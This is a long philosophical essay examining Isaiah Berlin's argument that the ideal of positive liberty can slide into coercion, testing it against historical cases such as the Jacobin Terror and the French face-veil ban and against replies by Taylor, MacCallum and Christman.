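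Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher who began as a follower of Kant, argued that uneducated people need education to become rational but cannot yet see why, so their teachers cannot wait for their agreement. He told the uneducated that they would recognize the reasons later. "Compulsion", he wrote, "is also a kind of education." Kant's individual uses reason to restrain his own appetites. Fichte kept Kant's belief in the authority of reason but allowed the people with the highest insight of their time to exercise that authority over the rest. Berlin called this shift from the individual to society "fatal" and "almost imperceptible".

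Fichte's appeal to later insight sometimes has force. A child who hated school may be glad at thirty that she can read, and her gratitude is some evidence that her teachers were right. Gratitude is much weaker evidence when the compulsion would have produced it whether or not the teachers were right. People whom a state has trained to admire it will later say that the training was good, just as Rousseau's lawgiver could expect approval from citizens whom his own laws had formed. Even well-founded gratitude does not mean that the child chose school at six.

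Auguste Comte, the French founder of sociology, drew the conclusion most bluntly. If we do not allow free thinking in chemistry, he asked, why should we allow it in morals or politics? Berlin thought the question a fair one for anybody who accepts the four assumptions on which the whole argument rests:

- All people have one true purpose, which is to direct themselves by reason.
- The ends of all rational beings fit into a single harmonious pattern, which some people may see more clearly than others.
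- All conflict, and so all tragedy, comes from reason clashing with what is irrational or immature, and wholly rational people would never conflict.
- Once everyone is rational, they will all obey the same rational laws and will be completely law-abiding and completely free.

Suppose half a town wants to keep a meadow as common land and the other half wants to build houses on it for young families. On these four assumptions, the dispute has one rational answer, and the people who reject it are reasoning badly. Someone who sees that answer more clearly may then overrule them without taking away anything they would want if they reasoned well. He can also promise that the coercion will end once everybody understands. Berlin asked whether any of the assumptions could be proved, or was even true.

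### Value pluralism

Berlin answered these assumptions with value pluralism, the view that people have many ultimate ends, that some of them conflict, and that no single scale can rank them all. The townspeople may all know the same facts and reason equally well, and still disagree about whether the meadow matters more than the houses. Both are worth having, but they can't share the same piece of land. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin thought that people can and must compromise between such values, but that every compromise means losing something still valuable, and that they should regret the loss.

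If pluralism is true, reason permits more than one answer. A fully rational person might then resist, so resistance would not be a symptom of irrationality. An expert also could not work out what a particular citizen would choose from what reason requires of everybody. Pluralism also explains why Berlin valued choice so highly. He argued that if people could be sure of reaching a perfect state in which their ends never conflicted, choosing would lose its central importance, and any sacrifice of freedom that brought that state nearer would seem justified.

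At the start of the lecture, Berlin said that where people agree about ends, the only remaining questions concern means, and "experts or machines" can settle those, as engineers or doctors settle their disputes. If the town has decided to build houses on the meadow, an engineer can say where the drains should go, but she can't use the same methods to settle whether to build the houses at all. Berlin thought that people who had faith in the final triumph of reason, or in the proletarian revolution, had to believe that every political question would eventually become a technical one, like the question about drains. Near the end of the lecture, he complained that those who grade all values on one scale treat moral decisions as calculations a slide rule could perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also applied the criticism to complacent "managerial" policies in Western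 democracies.

Pluralism is a better answer to Fichte than to the official who closes the tobacconist. Fichte needs a pattern that holds for all rational people, and if pluralism is true, there is no such pattern. The official needs only to claim that he understands this particular smoker. He could agree that human values are many and conflicting and still insist that, deep down, she cares more about her health than about cigarettes. Answering him requires the distinction between what she would choose and what she has chosen, which does not depend on pluralism.

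Someone can also reject pluralism without wanting to coerce people. Gustavsson (2014), in *The Psychological Dangers of Positive Liberty*, credits an anonymous reviewer with pointing out that someone might believe in one correct ordering of values while doubting that anybody can know what it is. Such a person would have no more reason than Berlin to let the wise take charge. Berlin tended to treat belief in a single true answer as if it came with certainty about what that answer is, but a ruler is dangerous because of the certainty.

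### Why people take the steps

Berlin described his seven steps from individual responsibility to an authoritarian state as "historically and psychologically intelligible", though "not logically valid". He therefore claimed less than many critics have supposed, since he did not say that a belief in self-mastery logically commits anyone to coercion. The logic fails most clearly at the impersonation step. A smoker can accept that reason should govern appetite, and even that her doctor knows better than she does what is reasonable, and still deny that she has chosen what the doctor recommends.

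Some readers find this unsatisfactory. Gustavsson (2011), in *Treacherous Liberties*, quotes Crowder's complaint that there are "several logic pot-holes" between Stoic self-mastery and Stalinist submission, and that Berlin turns from conceptual argument to history whenever he meets one. If the argument is invalid, a defender of positive liberty need not make it, and Berlin has to explain why so many people did.

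In *Berlin on Liberty*, Ricciardi explains the move from self-mastery to coercion through Berlin's belief that ideas influence people through metaphors. Berlin observed that people who picture society as a machine will draw different political conclusions from those who picture it as a growing organism. "Slave to my passions" is also a metaphor, and it suggests that someone ought to overthrow the master. Ricciardi cites a 1993 clarification in which Berlin said that he had regarded "inner" or "real" freedom as a metaphor when he wrote the lecture, and that political freedom was a different matter, directly concerned with coercion. This does not fit the lecture perfectly, because Berlin recalled there that Sophocles said old age had freed him from the cruel mastery of love, and called this an experience as real as escaping from a human tyrant. Berlin probably meant that the experience was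 real but was not an experience of political freedom.

In her 2014 article, Gustavsson emphasizes Berlin's word "psychologically". She takes him to be warning that positive liberty invites people, in a predictable way, to coerce others and call it liberation. She contrasts this reading with two others. If Berlin's claim was logical, he exaggerated, since several versions of positive liberty do not justify coercion. If it was purely historical, liberals may have little to learn from it now that the Soviet Union has gone.

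She had worked out the details in the 2011 dissertation. The process starts with a desire for all good things to be compatible, which Berlin thought very common. People who send a soldier to the front or force a child into school would rather not believe that they are taking freedom away, and positive liberty gives them two ways to avoid believing it. First, it counts some things inside a person as obstacles to freedom, so they can dismiss the child's objections as the product of such an obstacle. Second, it concerns how people form their wishes, not only whether they can act on them. Anyone who dislikes another person's choice can therefore suspect that the person did not form it freely, and preventing the person from acting on it then seems to take no freedom away.

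On this account, the would-be liberator need not appeal to reason. Gustavsson points to a passage in which Berlin imagined a ruler who sees himself as an inspired artist and humanity as his raw material. He wants to free people from timidity and convention, and may despise careful reasoning as another form of timidity. He would call the smoker's law-abiding neighbours inauthentic, whereas Fichte would have called them ignorant, and he could coerce them with just as clear a conscience.

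Her account answers Crowder's complaint, because people can be inclined to draw a conclusion even when it does not follow. But neither feature of positive liberty produces coercion by itself. A smoker who joins a clinic regards the obstacle as internal, and nobody forces her to join. Concern about how people form their wishes can even protect them by giving them a reason to resist propaganda and advertising. The risk of coercion arises when an onlooker is confident that he understands other people better than they understand themselves.

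*The Psychological Dangers of Positive Liberty* draws on psychological research into why that confidence comes easily. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward studied naive realism, the tendency to assume that one sees things as they are and that people who disagree must be uninformed or biased. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge studied how people resist political arguments that contradict their beliefs. The article's notes also cite work on the habit of assuming that other people know what one knows oneself.

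These habits make the official's confidence easier to understand, but believers in positive liberty are not the only people who have them. Berlin conceded that people could perform the same trick with negative liberty, and *What (If Anything) is Wrong with Positive Liberty?* concludes that his worries are reasonable about any concept of liberty. The psychological claim needs evidence that people who value self-mastery are more likely than others to describe coercion as liberation. In her 2011 dissertation, Gustavsson wrote that future research would have to test whether this pattern exists. She did find, from survey data, that valuing negative liberty and valuing positive liberty have different effects on how permissive people are, both morally and legally. That is relevant to whether they would restrict others, but people can support a ban without believing that it sets anyone free.

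## Historical cases of coercion in the name of freedom

Berlin thought that people had in fact moved from the ideal of self-mastery to coercion, although logic did not require it. Testing this against history means asking whose freedom a government claimed to serve. A firm believer in negative liberty could accept a government jailing rebels to protect everyone else's freedom. Berlin's charge applies in full only when a government claims that coercion makes the people it coerces freer. It does not fully apply when a government admits that it is taking away people's freedom now and promises them more later, even if it is wrong about what will follow.

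### The Jacobin Terror

On 5 February 1794 Maximilien Robespierre, the best-known member of the committee that governed revolutionary France, defended the use of terror before the National Convention, the country's elected assembly. In the speech, *On the Moral and Political Principles of Domestic Policy*, he called the revolutionary government "liberty's despotism against tyranny". He proposed to lead the people by reason and their enemies by terror, which he defined as "nothing other than justice, prompt, severe, inflexible".

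In a 1935 study that scholars still rely on, the historian Donald Greer counted 16,594 death sentences during the Terror. *Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*, a University of Trieste handout, lists his figures alongside later ones. Greer put the total number of deaths at 35,000 to 40,000 after adding summary executions and deaths in prison, but he left out most of the dead of the Vendée, a western region where a revolt had become a civil war. Jacques Hussenet estimated in a later demographic study that the Vendée lost between 140,000 and 190,000 people from 1793 to 1796. Across France, the authorities arrested at least 300,000 suspects. Only about 8% of the people the courts condemned to death were nobles, while 28% were peasants and 31% were workers.

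The courts convicted 93% of the condemned of sedition or some other counter-revolutionary offence. A single decree of March 1793 against armed rebels led to more executions than all the other laws combined. Robespierre's argument matched these charges. He told the Convention that "the only citizens in the Republic are the republicans", and that royalists and conspirators were strangers or enemies. Unlike the official who closes the tobacconist, he did not claim to be carrying out his victims' will, nor did he say that the guillotine would set them free, since he had already put them outside the people whose freedom he was defending.

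Berlin's charge fits the speech's programme of moral reform better than it fits the executions, although the threat of execution stood behind the programme. Robespierre wanted laws that would "direct the passions of the human heart toward the public interest" and suppress whatever turned people back towards their own petty concerns. "What is immoral is impolitic," he said, and what corrupts is counter-revolutionary. He wanted the republic to master its citizens' selfish passions much as reason is supposed to master a person's appetites.

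Historians disagree about how much of this came from Rousseau. Jacob Talmon argued in 1952 that Rousseau's idea of the general will gave the Jacobins their model for what Talmon called totalitarian democracy. Joan McDonald argued in 1965 that few people had read *The Social Contract* before the Revolution, and that the Revolution's opponents also appealed to Rousseau. Robespierre revered Rousseau, but so did many of the men who overthrew Robespierre. The Convention moved Rousseau's remains to the Panthéon in October 1794, less than three months after it had Robespierre executed.

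Rousseau denied that anyone could represent the people's will, while Robespierre defined democracy as a state in which the people act through delegates whenever they cannot act themselves. The only control he could suggest for the representative body was "its own virtue". The passage in Rousseau closest to Robespierre's argument is the chapter on the death penalty, which treats a criminal as someone who has left the social contract and may be killed as an enemy. If Rousseau did influence the killing, it was probably more through that idea than through the sentence about forcing citizens to be free.

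### Colonial rule as training for freedom

In *On Liberty*, Mill limited his rule against coercing people for their own good to members of a "civilised community". He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern people he called barbarians, provided it aimed to improve them and actually did so. The rule would protect them once they could improve through free and equal discussion.

Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858, and he had India in mind. His *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State* divided Britain's larger possessions into those ready for representative government, such as the colonies in Australia and America, and those still far from ready, such as India. For some peoples, he wrote, "a vigorous despotism" was the best training in what they lacked. *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, his essay on relations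 between states, went further, allowing "barbarians" no rights as a nation except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one as soon as possible.

Mill defended British rule in India partly for the sake of Indians' own freedom, since it was meant to train them for self-government. But he did not claim that they were free while under British rule. He wrote that when one country governs another, "the only choice the case admits is a choice of despotisms". A critic would have to dispute whether the training worked and whether its benefits justified the loss of freedom, and Mill's position left room for both arguments. His case shows that a promise of future freedom can be used to justify a great deal of coercion without the impersonation step.

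Mill also distinguished sincere tutors from hypocrites by whether they aimed at their subjects' improvement. He called rulers who did not "selfish usurpers", as criminal as any conqueror. But the rulers themselves judge whether they are aiming at it and when the training is complete. Mill knew they were badly placed to judge, because he thought foreign officials do not share the feelings of the people they govern and tend to trust whoever is most servile. He still gave the decision to carefully chosen administrators, and did not propose that Indians should be able to dismiss them. India became independent in 1947, 86 years after he first published the argument, and only after decades of campaigning by Indians.

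How Britain applied the doctrine also raises doubts about it. Mill praised the "fixed principle" that colonies "of European race" should have the fullest internal self-government. His stated criterion was a people's level of civilization, but the British policy he described distinguished peoples by race. An administrator who wanted to keep India for its revenue, or because he despised Indians, could have adopted the same policy.

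### Re-education through labour in China

Chinese communist doctrine gave compulsion an educational purpose. Mao Zedong wrote in *On Practice* (1937) that opponents of change "must go through a stage of compulsion" before they could change voluntarily and consciously. Fichte had said something similar about the uneducated. In August 1957 China's State Council created re-education through labour, under which officials could send people to camps without a trial and, at first, without a fixed term. The decision covered petty offenders, people who refused to work, and people whose employers had dismissed them for opposing socialism. It aimed to turn them into self-supporting "new people", protect public order and help build socialism. In a campaign that began that year, the Communist Party labelled about 550,000 people "rightists" and sent many of them to these camps. China abolished the system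 in 2013.

Improving the detainees was therefore one of the stated grounds, and the other two concerned everyone else. Besides obeying, detainees had to study, criticize themselves and come to hold as their own the views the party considered correct. This resembles self-mastery as Berlin described it, with the party deciding which of a person's opinions belonged to their better self. But Mao openly acknowledged the loss of liberty. In 1949 he had called the new state a dictatorship over "reactionaries", and said it would deny them the political rights it gave to the people.

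Robespierre permanently excluded his enemies from "the people." Mao also excluded his, but let them rejoin if they agreed that the party had been right. Like the later approval that Fichte counted on, their agreement was poor evidence that the party had been right.

### The French ban on covering the face

A much milder case comes from France, a democracy with independent courts, which in October 2010 made it an offence to wear clothing designed to conceal the face in any public place. Legislationline's *Act No 2010-1192 of 11 October 2010* (2010) lists exceptions that include health, work, sport, festivals and artistic events. The law mainly affected the roughly 1,900 Muslim women who wore a full-face veil, in a population of about 65 million. A woman who broke it faced a fine of up to 150 euros, a compulsory citizenship course, or both.

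The Conseil constitutionnel's decision *Loi interdisant la dissimulation du visage dans l'espace public* (2010) sets out why French lawmakers banned face coverings in public. They thought that covering the face could endanger public safety and violated the minimum requirements of life in society. They also thought that women who covered their faces, "volontairement ou non" (willingly or not), were in a position of exclusion and inferiority plainly incompatible with the constitutional principles of liberty and equality. The court approved the law, provided that it did not apply in places of worship open to the public.

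The words "willingly or not" imply that even a veil worn by choice is incompatible with liberty, so preventing a woman from wearing one looks like a way of freeing her. A separate article of the same law sets a penalty of a year in prison and a 30,000-euro fine for forcing another person to cover her face. That article protects women from other people's coercion, and a defender of negative liberty could support it without any theory about women's real selves. But the general ban also restrains women whom nobody has forced.

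One such woman took France to court. She said that she wore the veil by choice, though not all the time, and that she wanted to be at peace with herself, not to annoy anyone. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the gender equality argument for the ban. The judges reasoned that a state could not use equality to ban a practice that women themselves defended, unless people could be protected from exercising their own fundamental rights. They also held that respect for human dignity could not justify a blanket ban. They accepted public safety as a legitimate aim, but thought that France could achieve it by requiring women to show their faces when there was a particular risk or a suspicion of identity fraud.

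The court nevertheless upheld the ban by fifteen votes to two. It accepted the French government's argument that the face plays an important role in social life, and that a veil may infringe other people's right to a shared space that makes "living together" easier. The judges worried that such a flexible idea could be abused, and that a blanket ban might seem excessive when so few women wore the veil. But they thought democracies could reasonably disagree on the question, and that France was entitled to a good deal of latitude. The ground the court accepted therefore concerned other people's freedom. Berlin could have objected that the harm to them was slight, but he could not have called this reasoning an impersonation of the woman's will.

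### Green and the British social laws

T. H. Green, an Oxford philosopher and active Liberal, defended a positive idea of freedom in his lecture *Liberal Legislation and Freedom of Contract*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* dates to 1881. Many of his contemporaries thought the state should let adults make whatever contracts they liked. Green replied that such freedom is valuable only as a means to an end, which is the power of all members of society "to make the best of themselves".

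He began with a limit that his audience already accepted, that the law would not enforce a contract by which someone became a slave. He then argued that a man who agrees to work in an unventilated factory makes a similar bargain, because ruined health will leave him unable to contribute to society or develop his own powers, and that the state may therefore forbid it. The state may also make schooling compulsory, he argued, since a person without elementary knowledge is as "effectually crippled" in modern society as one who has lost a limb. The jurist Dicey, in his history of the turn towards state intervention, counted factory and public health laws as part of that trend, along with Irish and agricultural land laws that restricted freedom of contract.

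These laws did coerce people. An employer had to pay for ventilation, a parent had to send a child to school, and a worker could not accept a dangerous job on terms the law forbade. Green justified the laws partly by the worker's own freedom, but he also said that every injury to an individual's health was a public injury.

In a note to his lecture, Berlin called Green "a genuine liberal" but thought that many tyrants could use his definition of freedom. Under that definition, someone who chooses a pleasure that does not help him make the best of himself is not exercising "true" freedom, so a ruler could take the pleasure away and say that the person had lost nothing important. Green's theory also makes such coercion harder to justify. Religion & Liberty Online's *Positive Freedom and Paternal Government* reproduces a passage in which he objects to paternal government because morality consists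 in performing duties that people impose on themselves. A state that forces people to be good leaves them less room to become so. Green therefore wanted the law to secure the conditions for self-development, such as health and schooling, and to leave the development to each person. He thought a society that achieved these conditions without compulsion would be better than one that needed laws to do so.

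Britain's new laws did not lead to tyranny, so positive liberty does not always end in oppression, and Berlin had not claimed that it did. But Britain also had an elected Parliament, independent courts and a press in which opponents could attack the laws. Green himself campaigned to extend the vote without a property qualification, which would give workers more control over the people who made laws on their behalf. We therefore cannot tell from the British case how much his theory protected Britain from tyranny and how much its institutions did.

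### Cause or pretext

Rulers have reasons to describe coercion as liberation, so their speeches cannot settle whether they believed it. If the idea that coercion can free people was only a pretext, we would expect rulers with similar interests to use similar coercion, whatever they said about freedom. We would also expect them to apply the idea selectively, switch to another justification when it stopped being useful, and talk about power or money in private. If the idea influenced them, it should explain some coercion that their interests alone do not.

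The geography of the Terror supports an explanation based on civil war. By far the most executions took place in departments affected by the Vendée and Federalist revolts. Six departments had none, and well over a third had fewer than ten, although the same government ruled every department. According to the historian Michel Biard, three quarters of the condemned had been captured carrying weapons. Jean-Clément Martin, also excerpted in the Trieste handout, denies that there was ever a system of terror. He thinks the men who overthrew Robespierre invented the idea to make him a scapegoat, and he cites Albert Mathiez's observation that countries fighting a foreign war and a civil war at once have always resorted to summary justice.

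The timing is harder to explain by war alone. According to an introduction to Robespierre's speech *On Political Morality*, the government had largely pacified both revolts by February 1794 and the danger of invasion had receded. Robespierre still called for terror, now against secret enemies. Another introduction to the speech, in Fordham University's online sourcebook, counts 269 executions by the Paris tribunal in the preceding five months, with 5,434 people in the city's prisons awaiting trial. Death sentences across France fell between February and May, as one would expect if war had caused them, but rose again in the summer. Factional rivalry may account for some of that rise, as may Robespierre's belief that a republic depends on virtue, which made hidden corruption seem as dangerous as an army. But that belief concerned treason and moral purity, and he could hold it without thinking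 that he was freeing his victims.

France could defend its 2010 ban on face coverings on grounds of public safety and social life from the beginning. The European Court of Human Rights noted from the memorandum accompanying the bill that protecting women was not the ban's main aim, and it upheld the ban even though it rejected the argument from equality. The ban therefore did not legally depend on the claim that it freed women. That claim may still have won votes from members of parliament who would have been uneasy about restricting a minority's dress merely because the majority disliked it.

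The Chinese camps are better evidence that an idea shaped coercion, because they devoted time and staff to making prisoners study and revise their opinions. A government that wanted only silence and cheap labour could have just locked people up and made them work. The belief that compulsion could produce willing agreement helps to explain the extra effort, even if fear of opposition explains why the party arrested people.

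Green's case shows that ideas can also get too much credit for good results. Parliament had been regulating factories for decades before he spoke in defence of those laws. He may have made further laws easier to pass, but he can't have caused the ones he was defending. A critic who blames Rousseau for the Terror because Robespierre used similar language should, by the same reasoning, credit Green with the Factory Acts.

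An idea can also contribute to coercion without being anyone's original motive for it. A ruler who wants power needs clerks, soldiers and voters to cooperate, and some who would refuse to take away their neighbours' freedom will agree to help liberate them. The ruler's sincerity then makes little difference, because these helpers act on the idea whether or not the ruler believes it. This is the most plausible version of Berlin's warning, and it fits his interest in how people come to coerce others with a clear conscience. Confirming it would take evidence about the helpers, such as letters or testimony showing that they had hesitated and that the appeal to freedom persuaded them.

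Governments have long justified coercion on grounds other than freedom. The charges in the Terror were mostly about security, and Mill wrote that servility towards the gods had made people "burn magicians and heretics". Persecutors who believed they were saving a heretic's soul claimed to know his true good better than he did, and they didn't need a theory of positive liberty to do so. It is hard to say how often each justification has been used, since governments tend to offer several at once, as France did.

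Counting how many repressive governments appealed to freedom would not show how dangerous the idea is. If 80 of 100 such governments appealed to security and only 5 to their victims' true freedom, that would not make security the more dangerous idea, because almost every government appeals to it, including the mild ones. It would be more useful to compare governments that tried to promote their citizens' self-mastery with otherwise similar governments that did not. Berlin began from the disasters and worked back to the ideas, and never made that comparison. The five cases here were chosen because they are famous, so they can't provide it either. They do suggest that how closely a case fits Berlin's description is a poor guide to how much harm was done. The clearest claim that people's own choices were incompatible with their liberty appears in the case of the ban on face coverings, which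 carried a fine of 150 euros. Robespierre, whose government killed tens of thousands, mostly made the older claim that its victims were enemies.

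## Defences of positive liberty against Berlin

Berlin argued that the ideal of self-mastery had led, in steps, to people coercing others in the name of freedom. His critics can accept that this coercion happened and still reject one of the steps. Charles Taylor accepted that people misjudge their own purposes but denied that this entitles anyone else to judge for them. John Christman denied that a free person has to want particular things. Gerald MacCallum thought Berlin had mistaken a dispute about what a person is for a dispute about freedom.

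### Taylor on mistaken purposes

In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985, first published in 1979), Taylor complained that each side in the debate tends to attack a near-caricature of the other. Critics of positive liberty usually have in mind something like official communism, which holds that freedom consists solely of collective control in a classless society. This is only partly fair to Berlin, who had also discussed Kant and had called Green a genuine liberal. But it let Taylor ask whether a more modest theory, about individuals and their motives, would also justify forcing people to be free.

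Charles Taylor distinguished opportunity concepts of freedom, on which people are free if they have options open to them, even if they never take one, from exercise concepts, on which they are free only to the extent that they actually direct their own lives. On an exercise concept, self-deception, irrational fear and lack of self-control, the examples given in the RSA's *Broken Britain unhappy Britain Charles Taylor to the rescue* (2011), can make a person less free. Suppose a woman turns down a job she would love because it involves public speaking, which terrifies her, and a man keeps wounding his wife with spiteful remarks, although he cares about his marriage more than almost anything. Nobody is interfering with either of them, but Taylor would call both less than free, because fear and spite are blocking something they care about more, and neither would miss the feeling if it went away.

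Berlin could accept most of this. But Taylor also held that people can be wrong about which of their feelings are the obstacles. The spiteful man may not think he is spiteful, because he believes that his wife comes home late out of contempt for him and that he is only being honest about it. Unlike a craving for a cigarette, his resentment includes a belief that may be false. Until he finds out why she is late, he will sincerely say that nothing stands between him and what he wants. Taylor concluded that a person is not the final authority on whether he is free.

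Taylor rejected the step in which someone else, such as an official, claims to know what a person's real self wants. He argued that people differ in what fulfils them, so no official body could have a doctrine or technique for setting everyone right. He also thought one could rank a person's motives without claiming that people can do what they really want only in one particular kind of society. *Taylor y Berlin sobre la cuestión de la libertad* (2007) concludes that Taylor's conception of liberty can fit within liberalism and need not involve oppressive collectivism.

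It is less clear that Taylor can accept that people may be wrong about their own feelings and still deny others authority over them. If the man can be wrong about his resentment, his sister may notice the mistake before he does. Taylor's argument that people differ works against a ministry that applies one manual to everybody, but not against a sister who has known her brother for forty years and claims to understand only him.

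He can answer her by separating knowledge from authority. An editor may see before the novelist does that the last chapter ruins the book, but the book is the novelist's, and it changes only if he agrees. Taylor's own account of error also gives the sister a reason to persuade her brother rather than compel him. She thinks he would give up his resentment if he saw his wife's behaviour accurately, and the best way to find out is to help him see it. If he then recognizes the spite, she was right, but if he understands everything and still resents his wife, she was probably wrong. She would learn nothing by forcing him to apologize, and any later agreement would be as hard to interpret as the gratitude Fichte expected.

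But the rule that the novelist decides about his own book doesn't follow from an exercise concept of freedom. Someone who thinks that freedom consists in governing oneself well, and that this man governs himself badly, may conclude that compelling him costs little freedom because he had little to lose. To block that conclusion, Taylor needs a separate principle that adults may make their own decisions even when they are mistaken, and that principle protects negative liberty. His position is therefore stable as part of a view that also values non-interference for its own sake, which was Berlin's view too. (Taylor had a further argument, comparing traffic lights with restrictions on religion, but it concerns how to measure negative liberty.)

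### MacCallum's formula

In *Negative and Positive Freedom*, the American philosopher Gerald MacCallum (1967) denied that there are two concepts of freedom to choose between. He thought much of the confusion came from politics. Because people approve of freedom, partisans try to attach the word to whatever else they favour, and it comes to stand for many different benefits.

MacCallum proposed that every intelligible claim about a person's freedom has the same form: an agent X is free from a constraint Y to do or become Z. Speakers often leave out one of these parts because the context supplies it. "Free beer", for example, means that people are free from the usual requirement to pay if they want to drink it. So "freedom from" and "freedom to" are two parts of any claim about freedom, and it makes no sense to ask which is the true kind. People who disagree about whether someone is free disagree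 about what X, Y or Z should be.

A gambler wants to stop but loses his wages at the casino every Friday. One Friday an official locks the casino. Several people could then use MacCallum's form to make claims about freedom.

| Speaker | X (who) | Y (from what) | Z (to do what) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gambler at the casino door | The whole man, craving included | The lock | Place a bet | Unfree |
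| The gambler the next morning | The part of him that wants to stop | The pull of the craving | Keep his wages | Free, for this week |
| The official | The gambler as he would be if he were rational | The pull of the craving | Keep his wages | Free |
| A government minister | The nation | Its citizens' vices | Prosper | Free |

All four can mean the same thing by "free". MacCallum compared this to saying that an apple lies to the left of an orange, and then saying the same of their seeds. The second sentence is about different things, but "to the left of" means the same in both. The gambler's two claims can also both be true, since he may well be unable to bet and better able to save.

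The table also shows that the fault lies in the impersonation step. The official may be right that a rational version of the gambler would now be free to keep his wages. But he goes wrong if he concludes that the gambler has lost no freedom, because he has changed X from an imaginary man in the premise to the man standing at the door in the conclusion. Anyone can catch this by asking him to name the agent in each sentence, without taking a view on whether freedom is positive or negative.

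The formula does not prevent the official from insisting that the rational gambler is the only real gambler. MacCallum thought that anyone who redefines the person in this way needs arguments for it, though his paper didn't try to judge them. He described how people can arrive at such redefinitions innocently. Someone who worries about which of her wants will give lasting satisfaction may start to see her impulses as obstacles, and someone shaped by his family or nation may feel a threat to it as a threat to himself. MacCallum also thought Berlin had too quickly passed over the case of colonized peoples who might feel freer under a local tyrant than under a benevolent foreign administration. Berlin tended to treat this as a wish for status that people confuse with freedom, but MacCallum wanted to weigh the reasons for regarding rule by one's own people as self-rule. Those reasons may be good,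 but the local tyrant will also use them to justify his rule.

Defenders of negative liberty also face the question of who X is. MacCallum observed that they usually judge what a person wants by what he says he wants, what he tries to do or what he does, and that they had given little thought to cases where these conflict. The gambler says he wants to stop, but he bets every Friday. Someone who distrusts the idea of a real self, and wants only to respect the man as he is, still has to decide whether to believe his words or his behaviour.

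Skinner, writing in the London Review of Books, rejects the claim that MacCallum's formula covers every use of "freedom". On some positive views, he argues, freedom means having become one's best self, which takes more than facing no obstacles to becoming it. Suppose the gambler loses his craving but starts wasting his wages on things he thinks worthless. By MacCallum's formula, he may be free to live as he thinks best. By an exercise concept like Taylor's, he isn't yet free, because he isn't living that way. MacCallum could reply that some further obstacle, such as laziness, must be holding the man back, but if every failure is taken as proof of a hidden obstacle, the formula can be made to fit any case. Skinner seems to be right that the formula leaves something out. His point doesn't help the defenders of positive liberty much, though, because if freedom is an achievement, somebody has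 to say what counts as achieving it.

### Christman on how desires form

John Christman's *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (1991) notes that liberals can accept MacCallum's formula and still treat the person as fixed, so that only the restraints around her affect how free she is. Christman thinks this misses an important kind of unfreedom. Suppose a woman's upbringing drilled into her that wives must be subservient, however unhappy they are and however badly their husbands treat them. She moves to a country with many opportunities for women. Her husband abuses her but tells her that she can leave whenever she likes, and she stays because she wants to. Christman thinks she is unfree because of how she came to want to stay.

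His theory therefore concerns the history of a desire. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets four conditions:

1. She was in a position to reflect on the process by which the desire developed.
2. She did not resist that process when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
3. Her lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she had autonomously chosen to expose herself to it.
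4. Her reflection and the desires that result from it are minimally rational, which means that they contain no manifest inconsistencies.

None of these conditions depends on what the desire is for. Christman would call another woman free if she wanted the same subservient life after weighing it against real alternatives. He concedes that some people who live under severe constraints will therefore count as free. But his view also lets him reject Berlin's step from the ruling part of a person to a real self whose wishes are known. An official cannot infer that a smoker's wish is not really hers just because it is for a cigarette. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on this view, forcing a person to do one thing and not another can never make her freer.

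Christman used the theory against two of Berlin's objections. Berlin had described people who retreat to an "inner citadel" by giving up whatever wishes the world frustrates, and he compared this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. A slave could become free by ceasing to want anything his master forbids. Christman replied that the slave's change of heart does not make him free if his chains caused it, but he accepted that a person could become free this way if the constraint did not cause the change. He imagined a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave, and said that chaining the door would not affect the monk's freedom of action.

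This is hard to believe. Christman himself pointed out that the books on his shelf would become a restraint if a fire broke out and they blocked his escape. The monk might also face a fire, or change his mind. Berlin held that freedom depends on which doors are open, not on which ones a person wants to use. His view accounts for the monk's case better, although it does not address the wife's.

Christman's answer to the charge of tyranny depends on what kind of rationality freedom requires. He considered three possibilities.

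If freedom requires only consistency, a would-be tyrant would have to know better than the citizen how her beliefs and desires fit together, which Christman thought practically impossible. If freedom also requires good evidence, a better-informed person may sometimes intervene, as when someone stops a man from crossing Mill's unsafe bridge. Christman did not find that alarming, but he was wary of the requirement because better evidence is always available and there is no clear point at which an action becomes informed enough to be free. If freedom required correct values, a tyrant could justify coercion by claiming to know them, but Christman argued that it does not. A consistent egoist who ignores other people's interests may be acting badly, but people would not call him unfree for that reason alone. If two people commit the same wrong, one deliberately and the other under hypnosis, the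 first has something valuable that the second lacks.

The argument about values is the strongest part of his case, since Fichte could not have got far without claiming to know what rational people ought to want. The claim that outsiders can't detect inconsistency is much weaker. They can do so without access to a person's mind if they have a longer and more accurate record than the person keeps. A husband may notice that his wife gives a different reason every time she puts off seeing a doctor. A bank can see from the gambler's statements that he pays into a savings account on Thursday and empties it on Friday.

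Christman's conditions also require an assessor to judge whether the woman was able to reflect, what inhibited her, and whether she would have resisted her upbringing if she had thought about it. That last question is hypothetical in the same way as the official's claim about what a smoker would choose if she were rational. Christman does block the impersonation step, because the answer can't show that the woman has chosen to leave her husband. But it can show that her wish to stay isn't autonomous, and an assessor who has reached that verdict may stop listening to her. He has then dismissed her actual will without putting another in its place. Any further interference may feel no different to her, but he would have to defend it openly as paternalism, which is better than calling it her own choice.

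A strict assessor could, in the same way, find unfree desires in almost anyone without needing a view about the good life. Christman counts his own desire to sleep as not autonomous when he would prefer to go on working. For the sake of the theory, he also assumes that adults had childhoods free of manipulation, which he admits is highly artificial.

Governments could act on such findings without forcing anyone to live in a particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a state might pay for public education or subsidize unusual activities, so that people have more real options to weigh. This would require taxes, and some liberals object that people should be able to spend that money as they see fit, however they formed their preferences. These liberals see ignoring what goes on inside a person as a way of respecting her. Positive and negative liberty therefore still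 conflict in Christman's theory, though now over taxes and schools.

### Whether the danger is peculiar to positive liberty

In *What (If Anything) is Wrong with Positive Liberty?* (*Critical Review*, 2020), Alison McQueen divides Berlin's criticisms into worries about the inner citadel, tyranny and moralization. The moralization worry is that people will build a moral standard into freedom, so that only those who act well count as free. She concludes that a person might reasonably have these three worries about any concept of liberty, and that they are not compelling criticisms of positive liberty in particular.

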